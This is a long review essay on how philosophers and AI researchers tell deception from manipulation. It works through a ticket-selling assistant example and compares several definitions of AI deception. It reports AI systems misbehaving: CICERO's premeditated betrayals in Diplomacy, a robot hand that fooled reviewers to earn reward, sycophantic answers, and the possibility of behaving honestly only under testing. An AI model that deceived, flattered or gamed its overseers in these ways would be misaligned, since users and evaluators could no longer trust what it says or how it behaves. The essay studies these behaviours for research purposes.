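# How AI deception research separates deception from manipulation

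## What deception and manipulation mean, and where philosophers draw the line

Deception and manipulation are both ways of steering people without giving them good reasons. The two words overlap in everyday speech, and a skilled con artist does both at once, but philosophers tend to define them differently. They usually define deception by its result, a false belief that the deceiver meant to cause, and manipulation by how it works, which is by bypassing, impairing or pressuring a person's judgment. Someone can therefore be manipulated without believing anything false. Researchers who study deception by AI systems have taken both concepts from this literature, so the boundary between them is unsettled in AI research too.

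Take an AI assistant that profits from selling train tickets. It is talking to a user who is about to fly, and it could send any of four messages:

- (a) It invents a safety scandal at the airline.
- (b) It describes several real, recent plane crashes in vivid detail.
- (c) It makes the user feel guilty about flying, while stating every fact correctly.
- (d) It gives accurate figures for the risks of flying and of taking the train.

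Message (a) is a lie, and message (d) is rational persuasion, which means influence through facts and reasons that the user can examine and reject. Message (c) seems manipulative but not deceptive, because it appeals to the user's conscience without giving them false beliefs. Message (b) is the hardest to classify. It adapts an example from *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) of keeping someone off a plane by telling them about real crashes. A few vivid stories exploit people's tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily they can recall cases of it, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. The user may come to believe that flying is far more dangerous than it is, although every sentence they read was true.

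### The traditional definition of deception

Many philosophers prefer a traditional definition of deceiving: intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that the deceiver does not believe to be true. This is narrower than the dictionary sense, which is simply causing someone to believe what is false. James Edwin Mahon points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) that the dictionary sense would count a white object that looks red in a certain light as a deceiver. Mahon's own wording of the traditional definition is stricter, since it requires the deceiver to know or think that the belief is false. The looser wording comes from the philosopher Thomas Carson, and it also covers people who have no opinion on whether the belief is true. For example, if Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it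 is, and the bridge turns out to be dangerous, he has deceived her on Carson's wording.

Each part of the definition keeps something out. Steffi tells Paul that there is a talk on Lewis and the Christians on Friday. She means the philosopher David Lewis; Paul thinks of C. S. Lewis. She has caused a false belief, but by accident, so the word "intentionally" lets her off. Suppose instead that she tells him there is no philosophy talk on Friday, and is simply wrong. This time she did mean him to believe it, and she escapes only because she believed it herself. Failed attempts drop out for another reason: "deceive" is a success verb. A child who says she has no homework has lied whether or not anyone believes her, but she has deceived nobody until someone does. (A minority of philosophers do count accidents and honest mistakes as deception.)

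Under this definition, a person can deceive without saying anything false, or without speaking at all. Kant gives the example of someone who packs a bag as though for a holiday in order to catch a thief. True statements can also deceive. Suppose John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She truthfully replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks, but she had a date with him last night. Philosophers call her reply a palter. If John believes its implication that she hasn't seen Valentino, she has deceived him without lying.

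Omissions are harder to classify. Mahon separates deceiving people from keeping them in the dark. Someone who hides the newspaper page about a distant earthquake leaves the reader ignorant of it but doesn't cause a false belief. Omission can still become deception when the true statements that remain suggest something false. In (b), the assistant leaves out all the flights that landed safely. That omission wouldn't mislead the user on its own, but it may when combined with a series of crash stories.

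If we grant that an assistant can intend and believe things, then under the traditional definition the assistant in (b) deceived the user if it meant them to overrate the danger of flying, succeeded, and did not itself believe the danger was that great. If the stories only frightened the user without changing their estimate of the odds, the assistant did not deceive them.

### Three accounts of manipulation

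Philosophers have no comparable definition of manipulation. In *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, last revised March 2026), Robert Noggle sorts most of the proposed definitions into three groups. AI researchers, including Carroll and colleagues, draw on his grouping.

One group holds that manipulation bypasses reason. Subliminal advertising would be the clearest case if it worked the way people imagine, by influencing its targets before they start to deliberate. Taken that literally, the account excludes nearly everything people ordinarily call manipulation, so some of its defenders relax it. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, for instance, define manipulation as hidden influence, which its targets are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. A teenager who nags a parent for a new phone is a problem for this definition, because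 the nagging seems manipulative even though nothing about it, including its aim, is hidden.

On the trickery account, deception is one form of manipulation. A deceiver tricks people into a faulty belief, while a manipulator may also trick them into an emotion that does not fit the situation, or into focusing on something that hardly matters. Iago does all of this to Othello. Emotional blackmail is hard to explain on this account because it can work without trickery, as when a man truthfully warns a friend that he will sulk for a week unless he gets his way.

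Accounts that treat manipulation as pressure explain the sulking man well. They place manipulation between rational persuasion, which exerts no pressure, and coercion, which exerts too much for anyone to be expected to resist. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes it clear that refusing a drug will upset her; the patient remains unconvinced but takes it anyway. These accounts don't cover pure misdirection, because a manipulator can steer someone's attention without pressuring them. Noggle adds that most of these writers claimed only that pressure is one way to manipulate.

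The obvious solution is to join the accounts with an "or". Joel Rudinow did roughly this in 1978, when he defined manipulation as influence through deception or through playing on a supposed weakness. Noggle objects that the "or" doesn't explain what the two have in common. In a 2025 book, he proposes that manipulation always works by inducing a mistake, either a faulty mental state or a choice against the person's own better judgment. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen has given up looking for necessary and sufficient conditions. *An Elusive Concept* (2025), the opening chapter of his book on manipulation, raises the suspicion that no definition will capture manipulation.

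The disagreement has only a limited effect on how the travel messages are classified. Message (c) is pressure, and it is also trickery if the guilt is out of proportion. Message (b) exerts little pressure, but it is trickery if it fixes the user's attention on something that matters little to the choice, and hidden influence if the user doesn't notice how the vividness affects them. It can count as manipulation on either ground, even if the user forms no false belief.

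### How the two concepts relate

Whether (b) can also be deception depends partly on how the two concepts are related. Deception might be a kind of manipulation, as Carroll and colleagues hold. This follows almost directly from the trickery account, since a false belief is the clearest example of a faulty mental state. Vladimir Krstić and Chantelle Saville defend a version of this view in which deception is covert manipulation.

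Radim Bělohrad argues that all manipulation is deception. According to Cohen's (2023) reconstruction in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, Bělohrad reasons that manipulators always conceal their true intentions, and that this concealment is deception because it gives the victim a false belief about the manipulator's state of mind.

Cohen rejects both premises. Manipulation is often done openly. For example, a mother asks how her daughter can do this to her after all the hardship of raising her. The daughter sees what her mother is doing, but the guilt still works. Bělohrad replies that influence people see through but cannot resist is coercion rather than manipulation. Cohen answers with the example of drug companies that send attractive sales representatives to doctors. The doctors know why the representatives are there, and the method is still profitable,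 but it would be absurd to say that the companies coerced anyone.

Concealing an intention is not always deception, either. Nicole needs a shelf and could buy one from a shop, but she asks her neighbour Isaac, a proud carpenter who has had a stroke, because she wants to restore his sense of worth. Isaac thinks she has come only because she needs help. Cohen grants that Nicole manipulated Isaac and let him form a false belief about her motive, but denies that she deceived him. Borrowing a condition from Carson, he says that withholding information is deception only if there is a promise, a professional duty or a clear expectation that the person will provide it. Nicole owes Isaac no such disclosure. The travel assistant arguably does owe it to a user who thinks it is a neutral adviser and doesn't know it has a stake in train tickets. On that reasoning, the assistant could deceive the user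 about its motive even though the figures it gives about aeroplanes in (d) are accurate.

Cohen's cases against the opposite view, that all deception is manipulation, are weaker. In one, Larry tells false stories for the pleasure of inventing them and does not care what his listeners believe. Cohen calls him a deceiver who is not trying to influence anybody, but the traditional definition of deception requires an intention to cause a false belief, which Larry lacks. In a better case, a passer-by asks Smith whether the street leads to the market. Smith knows the answer but does not want to talk, so he spits out "No clue!" He is lying and means to be believed, but Cohen sees no manipulation because Smith never engages with the passer-by's mind or tries to work on it. This is plausible, but it relies on what manipulation is typically like, and Cohen concedes that it is not decisive.

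He concludes that the two concepts partly overlap. On this view, message (c) is only manipulation, and (d), judged by its figures alone, is neither. Message (a) is deception and probably also manipulation, because the assistant chose a lie that would frighten this user. Classifying (b) requires a more exact account of where deception ends.

### Convincing someone of a falsehood, or manipulating them into it

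Cohen (2018), in *Manipulation and Deception*, argues that to deceive is to convince someone of a falsehood, and that intentionally causing a false belief is not enough. For example, a drug company colours its tranquillisers blue because people associate blue with calm. Buyers wrongly conclude, as the company intended, that the pills are stronger than a rival's otherwise identical orange ones. But the company told nobody anything untrue, since pills have to be some colour and blue is not a claim. The same is true of a seller who makes a house smell of fresh pine so that buyers overestimate its value. Cohen calls such cases non-deceptive manipulation that causes false beliefs.

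Cohen argues that a deceiver supplies false content to a victim whose judgment still works normally, while a manipulator interferes with how the victim judges, which he calls the form of judgment. Deception therefore requires a falsehood that the victim would cite as the reason for the belief. He includes falsehoods that are implied or conveyed by actions, such as what Mary's remark about Valentino implies, or Kant's packed bag, which conveys "I am about to go on a journey" to anyone watching.

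Influencing people with true messages that carry no false implications counts as manipulation rather than deception. One shop posts a sign saying that credit cards carry a three percent surcharge. The shop next door posts the same terms as a discount for cash, and customers wrongly conclude that it is cheaper. Cohen says the owner with the discount sign exploited a bias but deceived no one, since both signs are accurate and equivalent.

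Under the test, (b) could be classified either way. The crash stories may work like the discount sign, where the facts are accurate and the user's habits of mind produce the effect. But listeners also assume that what they hear is relevant, so most would take an assistant that responds to someone's travel plans with crash reports to be implying that flying is unsafe. In that case, (b) is deception by Cohen's rule. Carroll and colleagues introduce their plane example as a true statement with false implicatures, which would also make it deception by that rule.

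Message (b) also exposes a gap in Cohen's argument. He reasons that a true message supplies no wrong data, so it can mislead only by disturbing judgment. But a careful user with no weakness for vivid stories might read six accurate crash reports, take them for a fair sample and raise her estimate of the danger to match. The unrepresentative sample would mislead her even though her reasoning is sound. Cohen could reply that the assistant implied the sample was fair, but then much selective truth-telling would count as deception again, and his new category would shrink towards cases like the blue pill.

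Don Fallis accepts that non-deceptive manipulation can cause false beliefs, but in *Deceiving versus manipulating* (2024) he argues that Cohen's definition excludes clear instances of deception. He defines deception in terms of evidence. Mahon records an older definition of this type, which requires the deceiver to bring about the evidence on which the victim bases the false belief. Under that definition, a man who operates on someone's brain to make him believe there are vampires in England has not deceived him. By an evidence test, the assistant deceives the careful user because she relies on the one-sided reports as evidence. The same message could merely manipulate another user, if the gory detail alone frightened her into the same belief.

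Such definitions need to specify what counts as "bringing about" evidence. In the older version, a man deceives his friend if he writes a book purporting to prove that there are vampires in England and the friend believes it, but not if he gets the friend to read someone else's book. By that rule, an assistant could be a deceiver if it composed its own crash stories, but not if it linked to news articles. It is hard to see why who wrote the material should determine whether the assistant deceived anyone.

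Where philosophers draw the line also has moral consequences. Cohen argues that deception is normally worse than manipulation, because we have a negative duty not to communicate falsehoods but at most a weaker, positive duty to make sure that other people's judgment stays sound. Fallis thinks that non-deceptive manipulation is even more common than Cohen suggests, especially online. On Cohen's ranking, much of what happens on the internet would therefore be a moral improvement on old-fashioned deception. Fallis finds that conclusion counterintuitive, and his own definition does not support the ranking.

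Krstić rejects the argument for the new category altogether in *Manipulation, Deception, the Victim's Reasoning and Her Evidence* (2024), a paper in *Analysis* that Noggle cites as a critique of Cohen. The strongest form of the argument is that compromising a victim's reasoning is manipulative and not deceptive, while exposing her to misleading evidence that justifies the false belief is deceptive and not manipulative. Message (b) casts doubt on this division because the crash stories can do both at once. The selection of stories misleads the user, and the vivid telling makes the user weigh them badly.

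If the argument fails, we lose a standard reason for abandoning the traditional definition, on which intentionally causing a false belief is enough for deception. Under that definition, message (b) is deception whenever the assistant intends the user to form the false belief and the user does. The blue pill and the brain operation are then deception too, though calling the surgeon a deceiver strains the word much more than calling the pill company one.

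## Defining AI deception without assuming beliefs or intentions

The traditional definition is hard to apply to a language model. To decide whether the travel assistant deceived its user with the crash stories in (b), we would need to know what it intended and what it believed about the danger of flying. Researchers disagree about whether such systems intend or believe anything, so many use functional definitions, which rely on behaviour, effects or incentives and do not require a human-like mind.

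### A definition from animal signalling

Biologists had this problem first. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators, and a biologist can study the trick without settling what goes on in the opossum's mind. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, a DeepMind paper about AI systems that act only by producing text, adapt a definition that the biologists William Searcy and Stephen Nowicki wrote for animals. A signal is deceptive if:

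1. a receiver registers something, Y, from a signaller;
2. the receiver responds in a way that benefits the signaller and would be appropriate if Y meant X; and
3. X is not the case.

In message (a), Y is the invented scandal and X is that the airline is unsafe. The user books a train, which benefits the assistant and would make sense if the airline were unsafe, but the airline is safe. The three conditions don't include what the assistant intended or believed. Strictly speaking, they don't require the user to believe X either, only to respond in a way that would make sense if X were true.

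Kenton and colleagues add to the first condition that what the receiver registers may include the withholding of a signal. Searcy and Nowicki had left silence out because deceptive silence is mostly an issue where animals cooperate, and most studies of animal signals concern fights and mate choice. People do want AI systems to cooperate with them, however. For message (d), the added clause means that if the assistant gives accurate figures but doesn't disclose its stake in train tickets, and the user follows its advice as they would a neutral adviser's, the silence can count as deceptive. Cohen would count it as deceptive only if there were a duty or a clear expectation of disclosure. Without that requirement, the clause is very broad, because an assistant leaves almost everything unsaid and some of those silences will happen to benefit it.

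The word "benefits" largely replaces the traditional definition's requirement of intention. If an AI system sends an untrue signal and gains nothing by it, Kenton and colleagues call that an error. Biologists have to infer benefit from evolutionary fitness, which is hard to measure, but developers choose a system's training objective, so they can check whether a response received more reward. Kenton and colleagues separate deception from error because errors have many causes, including chance, and nobody can remove them all, but developers can change which responses are rewarded. The definition doesn't require harm to the receiver, so white lies count as deception. Kenton and colleagues accept this because they would rather know when an AI system is saying something untrue, even if it helps the listener.

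Message (b) is still difficult. The assistant has deceived someone if the crash stories mean that flying is unsafe, but not if they mean only that these crashes happened, because X is then true. The definition gives no way to determine what a signal means, which is more or less what Cohen and his critics were arguing about. The benefit test also fails to exclude what looks like an honest mistake. If the assistant repeats a false report of a scandal from its training data and sells a ticket as a result, it meets all three conditions.

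### False beliefs as part of a pattern

The widely cited survey *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines deception as "the systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of "some outcome other than the truth".

"Systematic" means that the definition concerns regular patterns of behaviour rather than single statements. Park and colleagues use the word to set aside confabulations, the false answers that chatbots produce and unsuspecting users trust. It also means that we can't classify one copy of message (b) without knowing whether the assistant regularly sends crash stories to people who are about to fly.

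The "false beliefs" are those of the audience. The system need not say anything false, or anything at all. AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for the video game *StarCraft II*, sent forces as a distraction to places it was not going to attack. The poker program Pluribus made a large bet without the best cards and scared the other players into folding.

The phrase "some outcome other than the truth" plays roughly the same role as benefit does in the DeepMind definition. The outcome might be winning a game, pleasing a user or imitating a text. The system need not aim to cause false beliefs, as long as those beliefs are connected to something its training or functioning promotes. In one experiment, OpenAI researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball by rewarding it when human reviewers approved. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, so that it appeared to be grasping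 the ball when it wasn't touching it. The reviewers approved, and the training reinforced this behavior, although the system had no awareness that anyone was watching.

In an appendix, Park and colleagues argue that the definition works on almost any view of what AI systems are. They think there are good arguments that current systems do have beliefs and goals. According to functionalism, a leading theory in the philosophy of mind, a state counts as a belief because of the role it plays, not the material it is made of. Some functionalists would credit a system with beliefs whenever doing so explains its behaviour well, while others also require inner representations with special features. Among the sceptics, Murray Shanahan and colleagues say that language models only play roles. Park and colleagues reply that some of those roles are deceptive, and that we need to know when a model takes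 one on. Emily Bender and colleagues call language models "stochastic parrots", which predict words without understanding them. Park and colleagues reply that some predictions still leave readers with true beliefs and others with false ones, and that researchers can test which kind a model produces.

That last reply is weaker than it seems, because sorting outputs by whether they mislead people does not separate deception from error. The phrase about outcomes has to make that distinction, and for a parrot the only relevant outcome is a likely continuation of the text.

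Park and colleagues' most detailed evidence concerns CICERO, Meta's system for playing *Diplomacy*, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and often break them. Meta trained it on a "truthful" subset of its data and described it as "largely honest and helpful". Park and colleagues examined transcripts of its games. In one, CICERO was playing France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to help England if any player moved into the North Sea. Once England believed the promise, CICERO told Germany that the attack could begin.

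This example is strong because CICERO made the promise after it had planned the attack, so a change of mind can't explain it. The other betrayals are weaker evidence, because a player can break a promise that was honest when it was made. CICERO agreed on a demilitarised zone with England and soon afterwards proposed to Germany that they attack England, and as Austria it broke a non-aggression pact with Russia. CICERO also told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend, when in fact a technical fault had taken it offline for ten minutes. Park and colleagues suggest that this may have helped it win trust, but it may also just have been the kind of thing human players write. The cases show that CICERO could mislead people in several ways that helped it win. However, they are selected messages and don't show how often it lied or kept its word, which would be the most useful thing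 to know about a behaviour described as "systematic".

Park and colleagues discuss CICERO under the heading "Manipulation", but they describe deception. They call CICERO an "expert liar" that built a fake alliance, and England's player acted sensibly on a false belief about France's plans. Park and colleagues also use the two words almost interchangeably elsewhere, and their definition does not cover message (c), which works through guilt and need not leave the user with any false belief.

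Park and colleagues count sycophancy and imitation as deception. When Ethan Perez and colleagues gave language models a short biography of the user and then asked a political question, the models tended to give the opinion expected of someone with that background, such as support for gun control when the user was a Democrat. It isn't obvious which false belief the user ends up with here. In the imitation cases, models repeat common misconceptions from their training text, such as the claim that cracking your knuckles may give you arthritis. Park and colleagues reason that a model trained to predict how a text will continue is pursuing something other than the truth. They grant that these cases are less clear than CICERO, partly because the system may not "know" that it is misleading anyone.

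The reasoning about imitation is too broad. Every language model first learns to predict text, so any mistake it makes regularly would count as deception. That seems to include many of the confabulations that Park and colleagues wanted to exclude.

### How later work has used the functional approach

Researchers who accept Park and colleagues' definition do not always apply it to the same cases. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the University of California, Berkeley, quote the definition and broadly agree with the survey's list of risks, but they move many of its misuse cases, such as fraud and election tampering, to a category called "persuasion and manipulation". Their own threshold for deception covers only a model that can substantially and persistently deceive its evaluators. In a footnote,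 they call the regrouping largely arbitrary and say they don't mean it as a criticism. But a scammer who clones a relative's voice succeeds by making the victim believe something false about who is calling, which is deception under every definition discussed so far.

*AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls*, a survey by Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), bases its definition on animal signalling. A signaller sends a signal, and the receiver forms a belief and acts on it. The signal is deceptive if the action brings the signaller an actual or potential gain, if the action is rational given the receiver's belief, and if that belief conflicts with what the signaller believes. Chen and colleagues present this definition as setting mental states aside. It does leave out intention, but its last condition still refers to the signaller's own belief, which a functional definition was also supposed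 to avoid. They also allow the receiver's belief to be true. Suppose a booking system internally represents a safe airline as unsafe, but tells a customer that it is safe in order to sell a seat. Under this definition, the system has deceived the customer even though the customer's belief is true.

Chen and colleagues still focus on false belief when they discuss emotional manipulation. They consider an AI companion deceptive if it implies that it returns the user's feelings so that the user will spend more time with it, because the user comes to believe something false about the relationship and the system gains from it. They also say that manipulation is the broader concept and can rely on true information alone. A companion that made a lonely user feel guilty for logging off, without misrepresenting anything, would manipulate the user without deceiving them, like the assistant in (c).

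*From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) says it adopts Park and colleagues' definition, but it omits the phrase about an outcome other than the truth. It defines deception as producing outputs that systematically induce or maintain false beliefs, so hallucinations, such as invented citations, count as deception. The paper then places deception on a scale from "behavioural" to "strategic", which reintroduces the distinction between mistakes and deception within the category.

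Shi and colleagues give the example of a model that falsely tells someone a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The model could produce the same sentence for different reasons. It may lack accurate information and produce something plausible. It may have access to the mixed evidence but agree with the user because its training rewarded agreement. Or it may have an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that the false belief serves. Shi and colleagues want evidence of three things before calling the claim strategic: that the system pursues an objective, that it represents misleading the user as a way to advance that objective, and that it chose the output on that basis. They put CICERO's planned betrayals at the strategic end and most present-day sycophancy at the behavioural end.

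They also distinguish fabrication from omission and from "pragmatic distortion", which means misleading people with statements that are technically true, as message (b) does. All 50 benchmarks they surveyed tested fabrication, the category that includes message (a), while nine tested omission and only three touched on pragmatic distortion.

### Honest mistakes and the error condition

The main objection to functional definitions is that they count honest mistakes as deception. The requirement that a definition exclude such mistakes is known as the error condition. The philosopher Leonard Dung gives a more careful definition than most in *A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models* (2025). His minimal condition is that a system is capable of deception if it can behave in ways that cause false beliefs, or keep someone from acquiring true ones, and does so because those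 false beliefs help it achieve its goals. "Goals" here are whatever we find it useful to ascribe to the system to predict its behaviour. The word "because" fixes a flaw in the benefit test by excluding false statements that only happen to benefit the system. Systems that meet the condition can then differ in how skilful they are at deceiving, whether they learn, how inclined they are to deceive, how explicitly they represent what they are doing and how much they know about their situation.

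Thormann (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, a paper still in progress, argues that definitions of this kind can still count honest mistakes as deception. Suppose that Unicode has no seahorse emoji, but people on several internet forums insist it does. A language model trained on those forums represents the claim as true, just as it represents Paris as the capital of France. A user asks about the emoji. The model says it exists and, when she wants a source, convinces her by linking to one of the forum posts. If the model has the goal of satisfying users, and convincing them with sources serves that goal, its behavior meets Dung's condition, even though it only passed on a claim it represented as true. It also meets a definition by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, which compares a person's beliefs with those she would hold if she were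 well informed.

Most lies are not told because the listener's belief would be false, so Dung could not rule out deception by replying that this was not why the model cited the post. The assistant in (a) needs the user to think the airline is unsafe, whether or not it is. A better answer is to vary the incentive. If the assistant stops mentioning the scandal once it no longer profits from train tickets, it was using the story to sell them. If the model keeps asserting that the seahorse emoji exists whatever it stands to gain, the claim was probably a mistake. Shi and colleagues list comparisons of this kind, which can be made without examining the system's internals, among the ways to detect strategic deception. The comparisons won't settle every case, since a model that has learned to please users may defend true and false claims equally strongly.

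Dung was defining a minimal capacity, and agrees that in a system with beliefs, those beliefs matter more than whether the deception was useful. Thormann doesn't say this account is wrong, but argues that strategic deception needs its own definition and that researchers already discuss it in terms of belief and intention. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define it as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to bring something about, and distinguish it from saying something incorrect. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) defines deception as a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model "itself considers false", which is even closer to the traditional definition.

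To avoid the dispute over whether AI systems really have beliefs, Thormann proposes thinner substitutes, which he calls g-beliefs and g-desires (the "g" is for "generalized"). They are states whose function is to work together: a g-belief that p and a g-desire for q cause behaviour that tends to bring about q if p is true. They must also be separable, so that changing either one can change the behaviour. A thermostat has both, in a very limited way, because it combines a measured temperature with a target that someone can reset. An animal's alarm call that always triggers the same flight does not qualify. A system then strategically deceives someone if:

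1. its behaviour causes them to believe something false, or keeps them from believing the truth;
2. the system g-believes the truth; and
3. the behaviour results from a g-desire that they hold the false belief (or fail to form the true one), together with a g-belief that the behaviour will have this effect.

This is close to the traditional definition, with the human states replaced. The seahorse model fails the second condition. An opossum that plays dead whenever it perceives a predator gives no evidence of meeting the third, and neither does a chatbot that flatters everyone by reflex. The travel assistant would deceive strategically with (b) if it g-believed that flying was safe, g-desired that the user think otherwise, and g-believed that the crash stories would have that effect.

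Tarsney argues, in a passage Thormann quotes, that a system that can persuade voters to support an authoritarian, or its operators to connect it to other computers, "poses a danger regardless of what's going on inside its head". Thormann agrees, but says that his definition is a better guide to which systems can do this. A system with the right g-beliefs can keep track of what its listener knows and will accept, and adjust what it says, while one without them will be limited to reflexes and less systematic falsehoods. If a system did tailor its falsehoods to each listener, that would be strong evidence that it had the g-beliefs.

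This is a reasonable argument that strategic deceivers are more dangerous in any single conversation, but it is weaker for danger overall, because a reflex can do great harm when millions of people talk to the same chatbot. Thormann claims only that his definition produces fewer false alarms, and it does so by leaving out cases like the robot hand, which the people who trained it would certainly want to know about. His argument also helps the other side, because if tailored falsehoods are strong evidence of g-beliefs, testers can look for the tailoring directly.

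Another of Thormann's reasons for examining a model's inner workings is that a skilled deceiver may behave exactly like an honest system during testing. But the evidence on the inner workings of language models doesn't yet show that they meet his conditions. Several studies have found patterns of internal activity that track whether a statement is true. In one experiment, researchers told models to lie, then replaced part of their internal activity with activity recorded under instructions to be honest, and the models answered honestly. Another study found that models represent what characters in a story believe. Researchers still need to show that a model represents the effect of its own answer on the listener's beliefs, and that this representation drives the answer. Thormann suggests searching for such a representation at the end of a deceptive reply, then disrupting it to see whether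 the model becomes worse at deceiving.

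## Deception as a pattern of choices in a causal game

Thormann replaces human beliefs and intentions with less demanding inner states. In *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (2023), Ward, Toni and Belardinelli try to do without inner states altogether. They start from Carson's wording of the traditional definition, but treat an agent's beliefs and intentions as facts about how it would act if its situation were different. In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023), Sahbane, Ward and Åslund restate these definitions and use them to train agents that don't deceive. They credit the definitions to a longer paper, *Honesty Is the Best Policy*.

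### The war game

A structural causal game is a graph of chance events, decisions and payoffs. Hammond, Fox and colleagues developed the framework in *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) by combining game theory with the causal models of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Solid arrows show what affects what, and dotted arrows show what each agent observes when it decides. The game also specifies the probability of each chance event and the payoff from each outcome. To get the highest average payoff, each agent chooses a policy, a rule that turns what it observes into an action. Because the arrows are causal, we can alter one part of the game, for instance by giving an agent extra information, and work out how the choices would change.

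Both papers use a war game as their main example. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak. It knows which it is, but its opponent, the target, does not. The signaller defends or retreats, and the target sees this and decides whether to attack. The target earns 1 if it attacks a weak signaller or leaves a strong one alone, and nothing otherwise. The signaller earns 2 if the target doesn't attack. It also earns 1 if it defends when strong or retreats when weak.

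Suppose the target attacks only signallers that retreat. The signaller's payoffs are then:

| Signaller's type | Always defends | Signals honestly |
|---|---|---|
| Strong (90%) | 3 | 3 |
| Weak (10%) | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 2.9 | 2.8 |

A weak signaller that defends gives up the payoff of 1 it would get for retreating, but it avoids an attack that would reduce its payoff by 2. Always defending therefore has a slightly higher payoff than honesty. The target has no reason to change its policy either, because leaving defenders alone is the right choice nine times out of ten. The bluff would fail if more than half of signallers were weak, because the target would then do better to attack defenders as well.

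### Belief, intention and deception

According to Ward and colleagues, an agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it knows the proposition is true, and would act differently if it knew the proposition was false. To apply this to the target, we add a dotted arrow so that it learns the signaller's type. If it learned that the signaller was strong, it would hold back, as it does without this information. If it learned that the signaller was weak, it would attack. So the target believes that the signaller is strong, and this belief is false when the signaller is weak.

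Philosophers usually call this acceptance and distinguish it from belief because people can act on a claim without being convinced of it. Ward and colleagues argue that acceptance is what matters when agents have incentives to influence each other's behaviour. Their own example shows the difference. Every signaller defends, so a target that understands the game learns nothing from seeing one defend and still puts the chance that the signaller is strong at exactly 0.9. In Mahon's terms, this looks rather like keeping someone in the dark.

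An agent intends an effect if the effect was its reason for acting, so that it would have acted differently had the effect been guaranteed. Suppose the target never attacks, whatever it sees. Honest signalling then earns the signaller 3 whether it is strong or weak, while always defending still earns 2.9 on average. The signaller would switch to honest signalling, so its reason for always defending was to prevent an attack.

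This test also separates aims from side effects. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. Bob would not light the fire if the insurer were going to pay him anyway, but he would still light it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intends to collect the money but not to destroy the car, even though he foresees both.

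With these two notions in place, S deceives T about a proposition if:

1. S intends to bring about T's decision;
2. T believes the proposition, and it is false; and
3. S does not believe the proposition.

The weak signaller clearly meets the first two conditions. It also meets the third, which requires only that it not believe that it is strong. It would defend whether it was weak or strong, so by the behavioural test it believes neither, even though it has observed its own weakness. If the third condition required S to believe that the proposition was false, the bluffing signaller would not count as a deceiver. Thormann's stricter requirement, that the deceiver represent the truth, therefore can't simply be added to a definition that infers belief from behaviour in this way.

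Two further examples show what the definition excludes. In one, a submarine honestly signals the location of a minefield to another submarine, but noise corrupts the message and the receiver forms a false belief. The sender intended to influence the receiver's decision but not to cause the false belief, so this is not deception. In the other, a tennis umpire who sees the ball with 99 percent accuracy mistakenly believes it was in and calls it in. He intends the player to believe the call, but he believes it too, so the third condition is not met. That condition would also rule out deception by the chatbot that says there is a seahorse emoji, as long as it would have answered differently had it learned that there was none.

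Ward and colleagues explain the verdict in the submarine case by saying that the sender did not intend to cause a false belief, but their first condition mentions only the target's decision. This usually makes little difference, because if believing something is a way of acting, causing the action largely amounts to causing the belief. But a sender can also influence a decision without causing the false belief behind it. Suppose a traveller wrongly thinks his flight has a long stopover. A booking assistant knows that the flight is direct but never mentions it, and persuades him to take the train by offering a discount. He would have flown if he had known the truth. All three conditions hold, although the assistant had no part in his mistake.

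*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) makes a finer distinction between a model that repeats a falsehood because its training text made that falsehood likely and a policy that favours a false statement because it is expected to mislead. The booking assistant does neither. If the causal-game definition also required that a statement be favoured because it is expected to mislead, the assistant would not count as deceptive. But testers would then have to show why a system chose its words, which is harder than showing which decision it was trying to bring about.

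### What behaviour can reveal

Ward and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour may not reveal an agent's beliefs and intentions. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove a version of this. They imagine a medical AI that has learned exactly how two treatments affect its patients. Someone then wants to use it on people who also take another drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a new level. They construct two models of the world that fit all the observations so far but favour opposite treatments for the new patients. Watching the AI with its original patients can't show which model it is using.

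Researchers can learn more about an agent by changing its environment than by only observing it. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents a theorem by Richens and Everitt about agents that keep performing nearly optimally when someone changes how parts of their environment work. An observer who knows such an agent's goal can reconstruct an approximate causal model of its environment from how it adapts. Such experiments suit the definitions of belief and intention, which concern altered situations. A researcher can try every alteration in a small simulated game but only a few with a chatbot. The chatbot also may not perform nearly optimally under every alteration, as the theorem requires.

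Ward, MacDermott and colleagues tried the intention test on GPT-4. They gave it the goal of making the user say "banana", and when the user asked about breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. GPT-4 stopped hinting when the user mentioned a banana unprompted but continued when the user mentioned an apple, so the test gave the right answers in these cases.

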